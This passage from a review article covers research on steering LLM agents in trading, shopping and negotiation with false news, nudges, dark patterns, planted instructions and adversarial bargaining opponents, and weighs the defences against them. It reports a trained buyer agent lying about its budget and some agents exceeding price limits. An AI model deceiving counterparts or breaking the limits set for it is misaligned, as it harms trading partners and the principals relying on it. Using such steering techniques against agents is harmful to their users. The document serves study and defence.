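If both honest analysts want to hold, they outvote a news analyst who has believed a lie and wants to buy, but if either of them already wants to buy, there is a majority for buying. At least one honest analyst favoured buying on 44.6% of the days in question, almost exactly the attack's success rate. An adversary may therefore need to fool only one member of such a team when another already favours the trade the adversary wants.

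Discussion among agents can spread a false signal as well as correct it. With Qwen3-235B, news that favoured selling succeeded 29% of the time when analysts revised their reports after reading each other's, compared with 17% when one agent weighed the original reports. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, false information changed 74% of decisions made by teams that debated as equals, but 9% of those made by teams arranged around a central agent.

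*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also reviews 15 published trading designs, and its findings help explain why later stages offer so little protection. No design records a news item's source and also checks the item against a second source. Seven designs have released code, and none of it enforces a loss or position limit outside the language model. QuantAgent's released code lacks the risk agent that its paper describes. If a risk manager is also a language model and reads summaries of the same false story, it has no independent basis for rejecting it. The released systems are research prototypes that can't place orders, so commercial products may have protections that these prototypes lack.

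### From changed decisions to lost money

Na and colleagues also measured how one changed decision affected a simulated $100,000 portfolio. False articles changed about a fifth of the decisions they targeted, yet they raised the portfolio's final value by an average of $4 per attempt. The typical changed decision made no difference to the final value. For example, an order to buy does nothing if the money is already invested.

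False articles did more damage when they favoured buying throughout the three months. The voting team's advantage over buying and holding fell from 12.3 points to 0.3, while the other three designs lost 3.2 to 5.0 points. The voting team had the most to lose because its ordinary decisions had earned the most. False news can therefore lose an agent money even if it doesn't predict prices, because it displaces decisions that were better than chance.

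An adversary can also profit from many agents reacting at once. Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which 400 agents each held 300 shares and almost all of them read the same false headline. The agents sold within about four minutes, and the price fell by almost 10% before recovering. The agents' owners lost about 5% of their holdings, while anyone who had bet on a fall could have made money. The simulated market was thin, and all the agents in each run used the same model. Robinhood reported that agents were trading in more than 150,000 accounts by September 2026, but those agents may not hold the same shares or read the same news.

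### What historical tests leave out

Most of these experiments are backtests, which replay a strategy on past prices, so other traders never react to the false news. In April 2013, a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account took an estimated $136 billion off the value of the S&P 500 within three minutes. An agent that believed the tweet would have gained if it sold immediately and bought back at the bottom, but lost if it sold at the bottom. Those two outcomes would look the same in a test with one price per day. Yan et al. and Na et al. also left out trading costs, which matter if false news makes an agent trade more often.

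The test periods are also short. Apple's share price rose in November 2021, so falsely pessimistic posts cost money. The same posts might have saved money in a falling market, and Sua and colleagues call for tests over longer periods and in worse markets. The main tests in *Fake News, Real Crashes* used two consecutive trading days, so the thousands of decisions cover only about 30 market situations.

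A model's training data may also cover the period it is tested on. GPT-4o Mini, released in 2024, may have learned during training how Apple's shares performed in 2021, which could make it harder to mislead about 2021 than about next week. Na and colleagues avoided this problem by using only data from after their models' training. It can be hard to rule out in the other studies because, as *AI Agent Observability in Finance* points out, they don't record which inputs each decision used and where those inputs came from.

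In one replay in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Gemini seems to have recognized the 2013 tweet from memory. It sold in only 28% of decisions when the tweet included Barack Obama's name, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the story a hoax. It sold in 96% when the researchers replaced his name with "the President".

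## Why are agents steered, and does more reasoning help?

A trading agent that sells on a false headline and a shopping agent that buys whichever kettle has a badge may be making different mistakes. Research on language models suggests five main explanations, each with its own predictions:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model picked up human habits from the text it learned from | Agents make the mistakes people make, in the same direction |
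| It takes a cue as an instruction | Commands work whatever they are about, and bare facts have little effect |
| It takes a cue as evidence of quality | Relevant claims work, but off-topic claims and restatements of known facts do not |
| Training on human approval taught it to defer | Steering grows at that stage of training, and social pressure works even when it carries no information |
| It stops at the first acceptable option | Early and pre-selected options win, especially when looking further takes extra steps |

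Several of these explanations can be true at once. Human text and approval training would explain where a tendency came from, while the others describe what an agent does when it encounters a cue. For example, a model may have learned from product reviews that best sellers are usually good, and then treat a "best seller" label as evidence of quality.

### Human habits

Developers first pretrain a model to predict huge amounts of text. They then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good answers, and often train it further on people's preferences between answers. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether pretraining or the fine-tuning examples shape a model's biases. They fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own examples and on the other's, and scored the results on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining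 had more similar scores than models with the same fine-tuning examples, and versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a 2026 survey, likewise lists pretraining text first among the root causes of such biases. But a bias that comes from pretraining need not match a human one. On a test of whether prior beliefs distort logical judgements, T5 scored 0.50 after its original fine-tuning and OLMo scored −0.32, where a positive score means a bias in the same direction as in humans. Both models had learned from human text and had scored close to zero before fine-tuning. They also differ in architecture, so their training text isn't the only possible cause of the difference in scores.

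*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) provides stronger evidence against simple copying. Kraishan tested seven models on six biases, using five business scenarios for each. Only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. Framing reliably shifted them the opposite way.

### Instruction or evidence?

Buecheler and colleagues measured how strongly cues influenced GPT-4o by finding the price increase that cancelled each one out. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from experts in the right field offset a price increase of about 22%, while one from audio experts offset only 2%, about as much as a neutral sentence. This suggests that GPT-4o did not follow recommendations just because they sounded authoritative.

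Stronger claims of popularity were also worth more. Calling headphones a popular choice was worth 0.7% of their price, and mentioning over 1,000 customers was worth 1.3%. Calling them the best-selling model, with over 10,000 customers, was worth 12.9%.

The evidence explanation doesn't account well for framing, though. Stating the same return rate as the share of buyers who keep the headphones, rather than the share who return them, was worth 22% to GPT-4o. GPT-4o might have inferred that a seller who mentions returns has a problem with them, but that would be a poor inference given the actual return rate. Llama 3.3 70B showed no framing effect, while an expert recommendation was worth 14% to it, so its choices fit the evidence explanation better than GPT-4o's do.

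An agent that weighed evidence well would also discount claims by anyone who gains from making them. People often do this, and *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a finding that they trust scientific research less when they learn it was privately funded. Shopping agents are likewise somewhat cautious about products labelled as sponsored. But GPT-4o accepted a 13% higher price because of a sentence beginning "Our best-selling model", even though that wording shows the claim came from the seller.

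Obedience better explains why agents follow planted instructions, and perhaps why they fall for some dark patterns. Cuvin and colleagues suggest that agents fall for obstruction and social proof because they tend to follow instructions. They cite earlier work in which agents obeyed official-sounding pop-ups that people usually ignore, but their own experiment did not separate this tendency from other possible causes.

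No experiment yet shows whether agents follow defaults and expert labels out of obedience or because they treat them as evidence. A pre-filled number generally influenced agents more when the prompt called it the system's suggestion than when the prompt said only that it was shown by default. The agent could have read the suggestion as an order or as advice from a system that knew more. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that the label attached to a group affected models' answers more than the group's size did, and that experts were the most influential. It leaves open whether models treat expertise as strong evidence or have learned to comply with it.

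### Does approval training teach deference?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Training on human preferences is a plausible cause, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of how optimising for such preferences can strengthen sycophancy.

Measurements taken during training give this explanation less support. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three families of open models through training. The largest increase in sycophancy generally came from fine-tuning on example answers, while preference training added little or nothing. Even before fine-tuning, all the models often gave up correct answers under pressure.

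Counting changed answers can also mislead. If a user's claim always lowers a model's confidence by 20 points, a model that starts at 60% changes its answer and one that starts at 90% keeps its answer, although the claim moved both equally. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examined 13 saved versions of open models, some from before this later training and some from after. It argues that the training changes how confident a model is in its answer far more than it changes how far a claim moves that confidence.

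All of this concerns deference to the user, but a shop's label is not the user's opinion. An agent that acted only to please its user would have good reason to distrust the shop.

Agents do respond to social pressure. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, told models that they were voting in a meeting on whether to display a banana or an apple. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit, then told it that other people wanted the other. Four of six models followed the others more often when the ballot showed names than when it was anonymous, although the names gave no information about the fruit. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the named ballot but conformed much more when told that the vote would affect its evaluation. Five of the six also conformed more when the others had seen the room and so knew more about what would suit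 it.

The models therefore seem to follow others both to get information and to fit in. This doesn't show that approval training is responsible, because models could also have learned to fit in from human text. Fitting in also matters more for agents that negotiate or work in teams than for an agent reading a label, because a label can't reward or punish the agent.

### Does the agent just stop early?

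Stopping at the first acceptable option would explain why agents in Magentic Marketplace usually bought from whichever seller replied first. But order matters even when an agent sees all the options at once. Buecheler and colleagues showed GPT-4o both products in the same message, and it chose the first 56% of the time, and about 65% when the cues gave it little information. In ABxLab, most models preferred the second of two similar products, which stopping early can't explain.

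An agent may also stop at an option without having decided that it is good enough, contrary to what this explanation assumes. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that searched a knowledge base and judged how useful each result was. The agents often kept searching after judging the results useless, while two small Qwen models answered early regardless of how they had judged the results.

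### 3,600 shoppers with reasoning off or high

If agents are steered because they act too quickly, more reasoning should protect them. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues tested this in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (September 2026). They adapted a human experiment on buying missing items for a meal with friends. Each agent used a browser to shop in a simulated grocery store, choosing one of two products in each of six categories, such as tomatoes, coffee and pasta. It could change its choices before confirming.

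The researchers ran 600 agents on each of six models from three providers, half with reasoning off and half with it set to high, for a total of 3,600 agents and 21,600 choices. A third of the agents saw no nudge. For another third, the shop had already selected one product in each category. The rest saw a label marking one product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Each product was the target for half the agents, so without a nudge they chose the target about 50% of the time, with or without reasoning.

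These are the estimated percentages of choices that went to the target. I calculated the two Gemini models' figures for the label from the study's published coefficients:

| Model | Default, reasoning off | Default, reasoning high | Label, reasoning off | Label, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 92 | 86 | 96 | 98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84 | 73 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 89 | 88 | 91 | 99 |
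| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | 48 | 98 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93 | 88 | 83 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 99 | 97 | Almost 100 |

Overall, reasoning reduced the default's effect by 6 points and increased the label's by 2. The paper compares odds, so it reports these changes as a fall in susceptibility of about half and a rise of about 70%. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total fall in the default's effect across the six models. With high reasoning, the default no longer affected its choices.

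The effects also seemed to depend on model size. The study tested a flagship model (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and a smaller one from each provider. Compared with no nudge, the default multiplied the odds of choosing the target by 4.6 for the flagships and 15.9 for the small models. The label multiplied them by 108 for the flagships and 18 for the small models. Reasoning weakened the default's effect mainly in the flagships and strengthened the label's effect mainly in the small models.

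Halimeh and colleagues had not predicted these differences and treat them as exploratory. They tested only three models of each size, and some had no room to change. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 already chose the labelled product every time without reasoning, so reasoning could not make it more susceptible.

### Is reasoning a second mental system?

Halimeh and colleagues explain their results with dual-process theory, which divides human thought into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. On this account, deliberation weakens the effect of a default, which works automatically, and strengthens the effect of a social cue, which works only if the agent thinks about it. They present this as an analogy about behaviour and do not claim that models have two such systems.

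Even as an analogy, it has weak support. Reasoning credibly weakened the default's effect in GPT-5.4 and both Gemini models, and credibly strengthened the label's effect in GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. No model showed both changes, so the opposite changes in the average come from different models.

Switching reasoning off also affected different providers' models differently. To check that the setting worked, the researchers asked the models to count letters in words, including invented ones. Accuracy rose from 80% to 99% with reasoning. But the Claude models scored 100% either way, because they usually spelled the words out in their visible answers when reasoning was off. The OpenAI models rarely did this and gained the most from reasoning. The study found no clear effect of reasoning on Claude's response to defaults, possibly because switching it off did not fully stop the Claude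 models from reasoning.

A simpler explanation needs only one system. A label about customer satisfaction gives the agent some information about quality, while pre-selecting a product gives it very little. A model that writes out more steps before answering has more chances to use the label and disregard the pre-selection. The choices also weren't clearly mistakes, since many may have been harmless tie-breaking between two similar bags of pasta.

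Kraishan tested the dual-process prediction more directly by measuring how far each bias shifted a model's answers as the model used more reasoning tokens. The shift did not reliably shrink in any model. Reasoning models were 0.03 more biased than their non-reasoning counterparts on a scale from 0 to 1, but that difference could be due to chance. Kraishan's six biases didn't include defaults or social cues, so his results don't contradict the grocery results. But they are evidence against a general rule that deliberation removes bias, as is Cherep's finding that reasoning models only sometimes came close to human sensitivity to nudges.

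Kraishan's token counts also show that a model's reasoning setting is a poor measure of how much it reasons. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens per answer whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and DeepSeek-R1 used over 1,000 when the limit was zero.

### When more reasoning seems to make things worse

When Cuvin and colleagues raised the reasoning budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 256 tokens to 16,384, the success rate of dark patterns rose from 38% to 71%. In one task, a pop-up urged the agent to buy a particular air fryer before it disappeared. With the small budget, the agent closed the pop-up, dismissed it as marketing, and bought a different air fryer. With the large budget, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the message "could be a clue that it's a worthwhile product" and bought the advertised one. The evidence explanation applies here, because the agent treated the pop-up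 as evidence of the product's quality, even though it was poor evidence.

The overall rise in deception may have occurred mainly because more reasoning helped the agent get far enough to encounter the trick. With the small budget, the agent completed only 16% of its tasks, and at least 46% of its runs ended in neither success nor deception. With the large budget, it completed 27%. If no run was both a success and a deception, the agent was deceived in about 70% of the runs that ended in one or the other with the small budget, and 73% with the large one. OpenAI's o3 was deceived about equally often at every level of effort.

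The same doubt applies to model size. Dark patterns worked on the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model in 39% of runs and on the largest in 74%, but the largest model also completed more tasks, 39% compared with 12%.

### Are newer and stronger models harder to steer?

*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases using written questions and found that models with more than 32 billion parameters were less susceptible, by up to 39.5%. This advantage does not reliably carry over to agents that take actions.

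A model's training seems to affect how well it resists planted instructions more than its capability does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%, and robustness depended more on model family and training than on capability. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against automatically generated attacks, and *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the model resisted planted instructions better than the company's earlier models in every evaluation.

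Newer or larger models are not always more resistant. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded 26% of the time against GPT-5, 13% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8% against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano.

Comparisons between generations rarely reveal the cause of an improvement, since developers change a model's size, data and training together. The direction also differs between kinds of manipulation:

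| Manipulation | Effect on newer or larger models | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Usually weaker, with exceptions | Weaker in three of the six grocery models |
| Popularity and satisfaction labels | Stronger on the flagships in the grocery study | Slightly stronger in two of the six |
| Framing and anchoring | Weaker in written questions, though rewording an auction misled Claude Sonnet 5 | No reliable change |
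| Order of options | No steady trend | Weaker in Wadi and Ma's tests |
| Dark patterns | Mixed: GPT-5.1 avoided pop-ups but missed small overcharges | Stronger on Gemini 2.5 Flash, unchanged on o3 |
| Planted instructions | Weaker when developers train against them | Unclear |
| Pressure in bargaining | Fewer losing deals with ordinary counterparts, but GPT-5.2 still lost to an opponent that searched for its weaknesses | Unclear |
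| Timed rewards | Unknown, because the adversarial tests used old models | Unknown |
| False news | Mixed: GPT-5.6 Luna doubted some hoaxes and sold on others | Unclear |

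## What makes agents harder to steer?

An agent that refuses every purchase can't be steered towards an adversary's preferred product, but it is also useless for shopping. A useful defence has to reduce the principal's losses, keep working when the adversary changes tactics, and interfere little with the agent's work when nobody is attacking.

In ordinary use, a defence against steering can do more harm than good if it makes the agent abandon errands. Suppose one shop in ten steers the agent to the copper kettle, which leaves the shopper $8 worse off. A perfect defence saves her an average of 80 cents per errand. But each abandoned errand loses her the $15 surplus on a steel kettle, so if the defence also makes the agent abandon more than about 5% of its errands, she is better off without it.

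Most tests of defences measure only the reduction in losses, usually against an adversary that stays the same.

### Rules distilled from lost games

Wang and colleagues repaired their agents with a method they call attack distillation. They selected each agent's worst matches against the opponent that had searched for its weaknesses. In three of the four games, these were matches in which the agent lost points when it could have kept zero by refusing, and in the auction, matches in which the opponent's surplus was at least 25. The agent's own model then summarised its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules, which the researchers added to the start of its prompt.

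These are the agents' average surpluses in the bargaining game. The first column is an upper limit, calculated from the ordinary opponent's average and the 40 points that a deal leaves to share:

| Agent's model | Ordinary opponent (at most) | Opponent after search | Same opponent, agent has rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.5 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.0 | −24.45 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 18.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
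| GLM-4.6 | 18.0 | −15.25 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 18.75 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.75 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

With the rules, the agents no longer made a loss on average, but they still earned less than half of what an even split would have brought them. Qwen's results did not vary, so it probably accepted the same 65-to-35 split in every game instead of holding out for a fair share.

The test used the same opponent that had caused the original losses, and that opponent did not search for a new strategy. A rule against obeying supposed auditors would stop an opponent that always poses as an auditor, but a new search might find another disguise. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that the agents still did well against re-optimised opponents in most settings, though a minority of cases needed more rounds of repair. Their main comparison also has no games between a repaired agent and an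 ordinary opponent, so it can't show whether the rules make an agent refuse fair offers.

### Telling an agent what to ignore

A simpler defence is to warn the agent about a known bias. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues told their shopping agents to ignore a product's position and judge only its description, price, ratings, reviews and tags. With this warning, being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.5 instead of 1.9 (the coefficient fell from 0.659 to 0.420). But Gemini's preference for the third column grew, so the warning shifted part of the bias instead of removing it.

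The paper reports no significant change for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. Claude's top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039, which seems large relative to the published standard errors, but being in the top row still nearly tripled a product's odds of being chosen.

Telling the agents that the user was price-sensitive had a much larger effect. The "Overall Pick" badge lost almost all its influence on Claude and GPT-4.1, and most of its influence on Gemini. The instruction also made the agents give less weight to quality. By the published coefficients, a rating 0.1 higher offset a 34% higher price for Gemini without the instruction, but only a 2% higher price with it. A seller could adapt by advertising a low price and adding a fee at checkout.

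General advice to be careful can backfire. When Zhu and colleagues told model bidders to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of written plans that did so rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids did not detectably improve. Telling the models to act as risk-averse bidders raised their average error from $3.20 to $4.71. A defence may therefore make an agent sound more careful without improving its choices.

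Software could shuffle the products before the agent sees them. The agent would still favour some positions, but sellers could no longer pay for them. Allouah and colleagues conclude that removing position bias probably requires a change in design, though they did not test shuffling as a defence.

### Training a tougher buyer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, changed the model itself. They had a Qwen3-30B buyer haggle repeatedly over 802 products, and trained it to favour responses that earned a higher reward. If the buyer's budget is *B*, the seller's cost is *C* and they agree on a price *P*, the reward is

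(*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|.

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, the buyer scores 0.75 by agreeing on a price of $35. The buyer scores 0 by walking away, and offering more than the budget ends the negotiation with a penalty of −1. When the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, walking away is the buyer's best result.

The researchers then tested the buyer on 128 new products, including against sellers with hostile styles that it had not met in training. The table shows the average share of the available surplus that buyers kept in completed deals:

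| Seller's behaviour | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24% | 84% | 44% |
| Begs for a higher price | 15% | 70% | 42% |
| Insults and threatens | 5% | 50% | 14% |
| Refuses nearly every offer | 0% | 13% | 2% |

Training cut the rate at which the buyer offered more than its budget from 10.35% to 0.10% with the ordinary seller. It also raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 73% to 92%, so toughness did not lose the buyer deals there. Toughness lost more deals against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller than the one used in training. The trained buyer reached a deal in 75% of those negotiations, compared with 91% when GPT-5.4 was also the buyer, though the trained buyer still earned more overall.

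These results show that training can protect a buyer from pressure it has not seen before. But each hostile seller followed a fixed style and did not search for the buyer's weaknesses, so the protection may not hold against an adversary that adapts. Wang and colleagues propose alternating between retraining the agent and letting a new opponent search it for weaknesses.

Training also made the buyer less honest. In one published example, it had a budget of $56 but opened at $10, said it could go no higher than $30, and got that price. A firm may be happy with that result, but its suppliers' agents could mislead it in turn if they were trained the same way.

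### Taking the price out of the model's hands

An agent may break a limit written in its prompt. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, lists among its "hard rules" that a buyer must never accept a price above its reservation price. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning never offered more than its private budget, while Llama 3.3 70B exceeded its budget in 16% of negotiations with an ordinary seller.

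Software can enforce the limit instead. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, describe a system for brokers who hire carriers to move goods. A formula calculates every price, and the language model only puts the offers into words. If *L* is the lowest rate, *G* is the target rate and *t* is the fraction of the rounds completed, the broker offers

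*L* + *t*^(1/β) × (*G* − *L*).

The number β is 3 divided by the percentage gap between *L* and *G*. Suppose the lowest rate is $1,800. With a target of $1,980, the gap is 10%, so β is 0.3 and the broker offers only $1,818 at the halfway point. With a target of $1,836, the gap is 2%, so β is 1.5 and the halfway offer is $1,823. The broker therefore concedes more slowly when it has more to gain. Other rules stop it from withdrawing an offer if the target changes partway through, and it uses a separate maximum rate to decide when to walk away.

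The formula calculates prices without reading messages, so a carrier's plea or false claim of authority can't change them. This protection comes from the design. The paper's three experiments compared bargaining strategies across a total of 115,125 simulated negotiations and did not specifically test planted instructions. The formula achieved about the same savings and agreement rate as a broker run freely by a 20-billion-parameter language model, so using it probably sacrifices little in ordinary negotiations.

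An adversarial carrier that has worked out the formula and the deadline could still wait for the last round, when the offer reaches the target. It could also try to corrupt the market data used to set the target. The maximum rate limits the damage from waiting, but not from false data that raises the maximum.

The same idea would work in the 100-point bargaining game. A few lines of code could block any deal that gave the agent fewer than 30 points, its private cost. The opponent could still lie about the scoring and push the agent down to exactly 30 points, leaving it no surplus, but could not make it take a loss. Wang and colleagues did not test such a limit.

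Choosing the right limit is harder in a shop. A $40 budget won't stop the agent from buying the copper kettle for $38. A limit of $33, the price of the steel kettle at a second shop, would stop it, but someone first has to determine that the two kettles are equally good for this shopper. If kettle prices then rise everywhere, an outdated limit will leave her without one.

### Checking the decision before it takes effect

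A second model that reviews the first one's proposals may miss the same problems. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026), a model drafted five messages that met every requirement in its prompt but missed at least one that the prompt left out. A judge given the same prompt approved four of the five. The paper attributes this to a blind spot shared by two copies of one model. But the judge's prompt left out the missing requirement too, so a different model might have done no better.

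Fixed rules were more dependable in that system. Software ended one scenario at the fourth turn because the conversation was repeating itself, and it detected a deadlock in another at the third message. These checks limited the cost regardless of what the model wrote.

A reviewer is more useful if it has information that the adversary can't influence, which the risk managers in the trading teams lacked. Before a purchase, ordinary code could compare the basket with the shopper's order and add up the listed prices. If it reads the page correctly, that check should catch a $9 guarantee she didn't ask for or the 20% overcharge that GPT-5.1 always missed. But it wouldn't flag the copper kettle if the agent had chosen it, because the basket would match the agent's choice.

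### What human supervisors catch and miss

Tang and colleagues, who tested agents on 16 websites with dark patterns, also studied human supervision. Each of 22 people did eight of the tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the other eight. They could pause the recording, let it continue if they approved of what the agent was doing, or skip the rest if they disagreed.

The paper says that supervision improved the results in 14 of the 16 tasks. Its published rates show improvements in ten, no change in four where people working alone had already avoided the trick every time, and declines in two. Operator also deserves much of the credit, because it had avoided 11 of the tricks by itself in the earlier tests. In the other five tasks, it had stopped to ask the user. These are the shares of people who avoided the trick in those five:

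| Trick | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default | 33% | 80% |
| Confusing consent question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration made to look compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Asking a person helped most with defaults and consent questions. With the last three tricks, at least half of the supervisors let the manipulation through. Each task had so few people that the smaller differences could be chance.

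Supervisors often succeeded without recognising the manipulation. They stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Stopping had little downside in an experiment, but a real shopper would still need to buy the product.

Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. They said they noticed no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of those they did alone. One participant said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, which often made them miss actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice.

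Supervision therefore takes up much of the time and attention that delegation was supposed to save the shopper. Tang and colleagues propose showing what the agent inspected and highlighting risky details on the page itself. One participant wanted the agent to present its top three choices before buying. In the kettle shop, the shopper could then see the $30 steel kettle beside the $38 copper one when the agent asks for approval. The study did not test these ideas, and a shop could adapt by making the details it wants people to miss look routine.

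### Changing the rules of the market

A marketplace can also make good choices easier to recognise. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, Zhu and colleagues added a short explanation that a bid determines whether the agent wins, not what it pays. The average bidding error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. It fell to $1.29 when they spelled out what happens if the agent wins or loses. In a school-choice task, the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 4.2% to 0.2% when they explained that a rejection only moves a student on to the next choice.

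Switching to an ascending auction also helped. In this format, the price rises step by step and the agent decides only whether to stay or leave. If the item is worth $30 to the agent and the price is $20, leaving earns nothing, while staying until $30 can't lead to a loss. The agent can work this out without considering every possible rival bid. Average underbidding across four models fell from $2.67 to about 50 cents.

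The four models were fairly old, and newer ones already bid almost perfectly under the standard description. The two auction improvements narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for all 20 prompts tested. No adversary took part. An explanation of the payoffs protects an agent only if it comes from the marketplace rather than an opponent.

Rules can also remove the reward for bluffing. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had five agents on one side of a market seek partners among five on the other, in scenarios involving jobs, high schools and nurseries. In some trials, the agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds. In others, one side submitted rankings and a fixed procedure matched the two sides.

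One of these procedures, deferred acceptance, sends each student's application to the school they ranked first. Each school provisionally keeps its preferred applicant, and rejected students apply to their next choice until no one is rejected. A rejection never hurts a student's chances at the next school, so an honest ranking is the best strategy. In two sets of preferences taken from a human experiment, agents ranked the options honestly 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people.

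Deferred acceptance also led to better matches. A match is stable if no student and school would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When agents negotiated freely with randomly assigned partners, matches were stable in only 60% of trials in the best setting. Free negotiation worked better when agents chose whom to contact, and in a few settings it almost always produced stable matches.

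However, Gemini 2.5 Flash was typically honest only 70 to 90% of the time under top trading cycles, a more complicated procedure in which honesty is also the best strategy. Under the Boston procedure, where honesty is not always the best strategy, agents often misreported and gained by it. Some agents also named the procedure or its best strategy without being told, so they may do worse with unfamiliar rules.

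Hoshino and colleagues did not include an adversary trying to deceive the other agents. If a procedure accepted only rankings, an adversary could not pose as an auditor in a chat, but the agents would still have to trust whoever runs the procedure and describes its rules.
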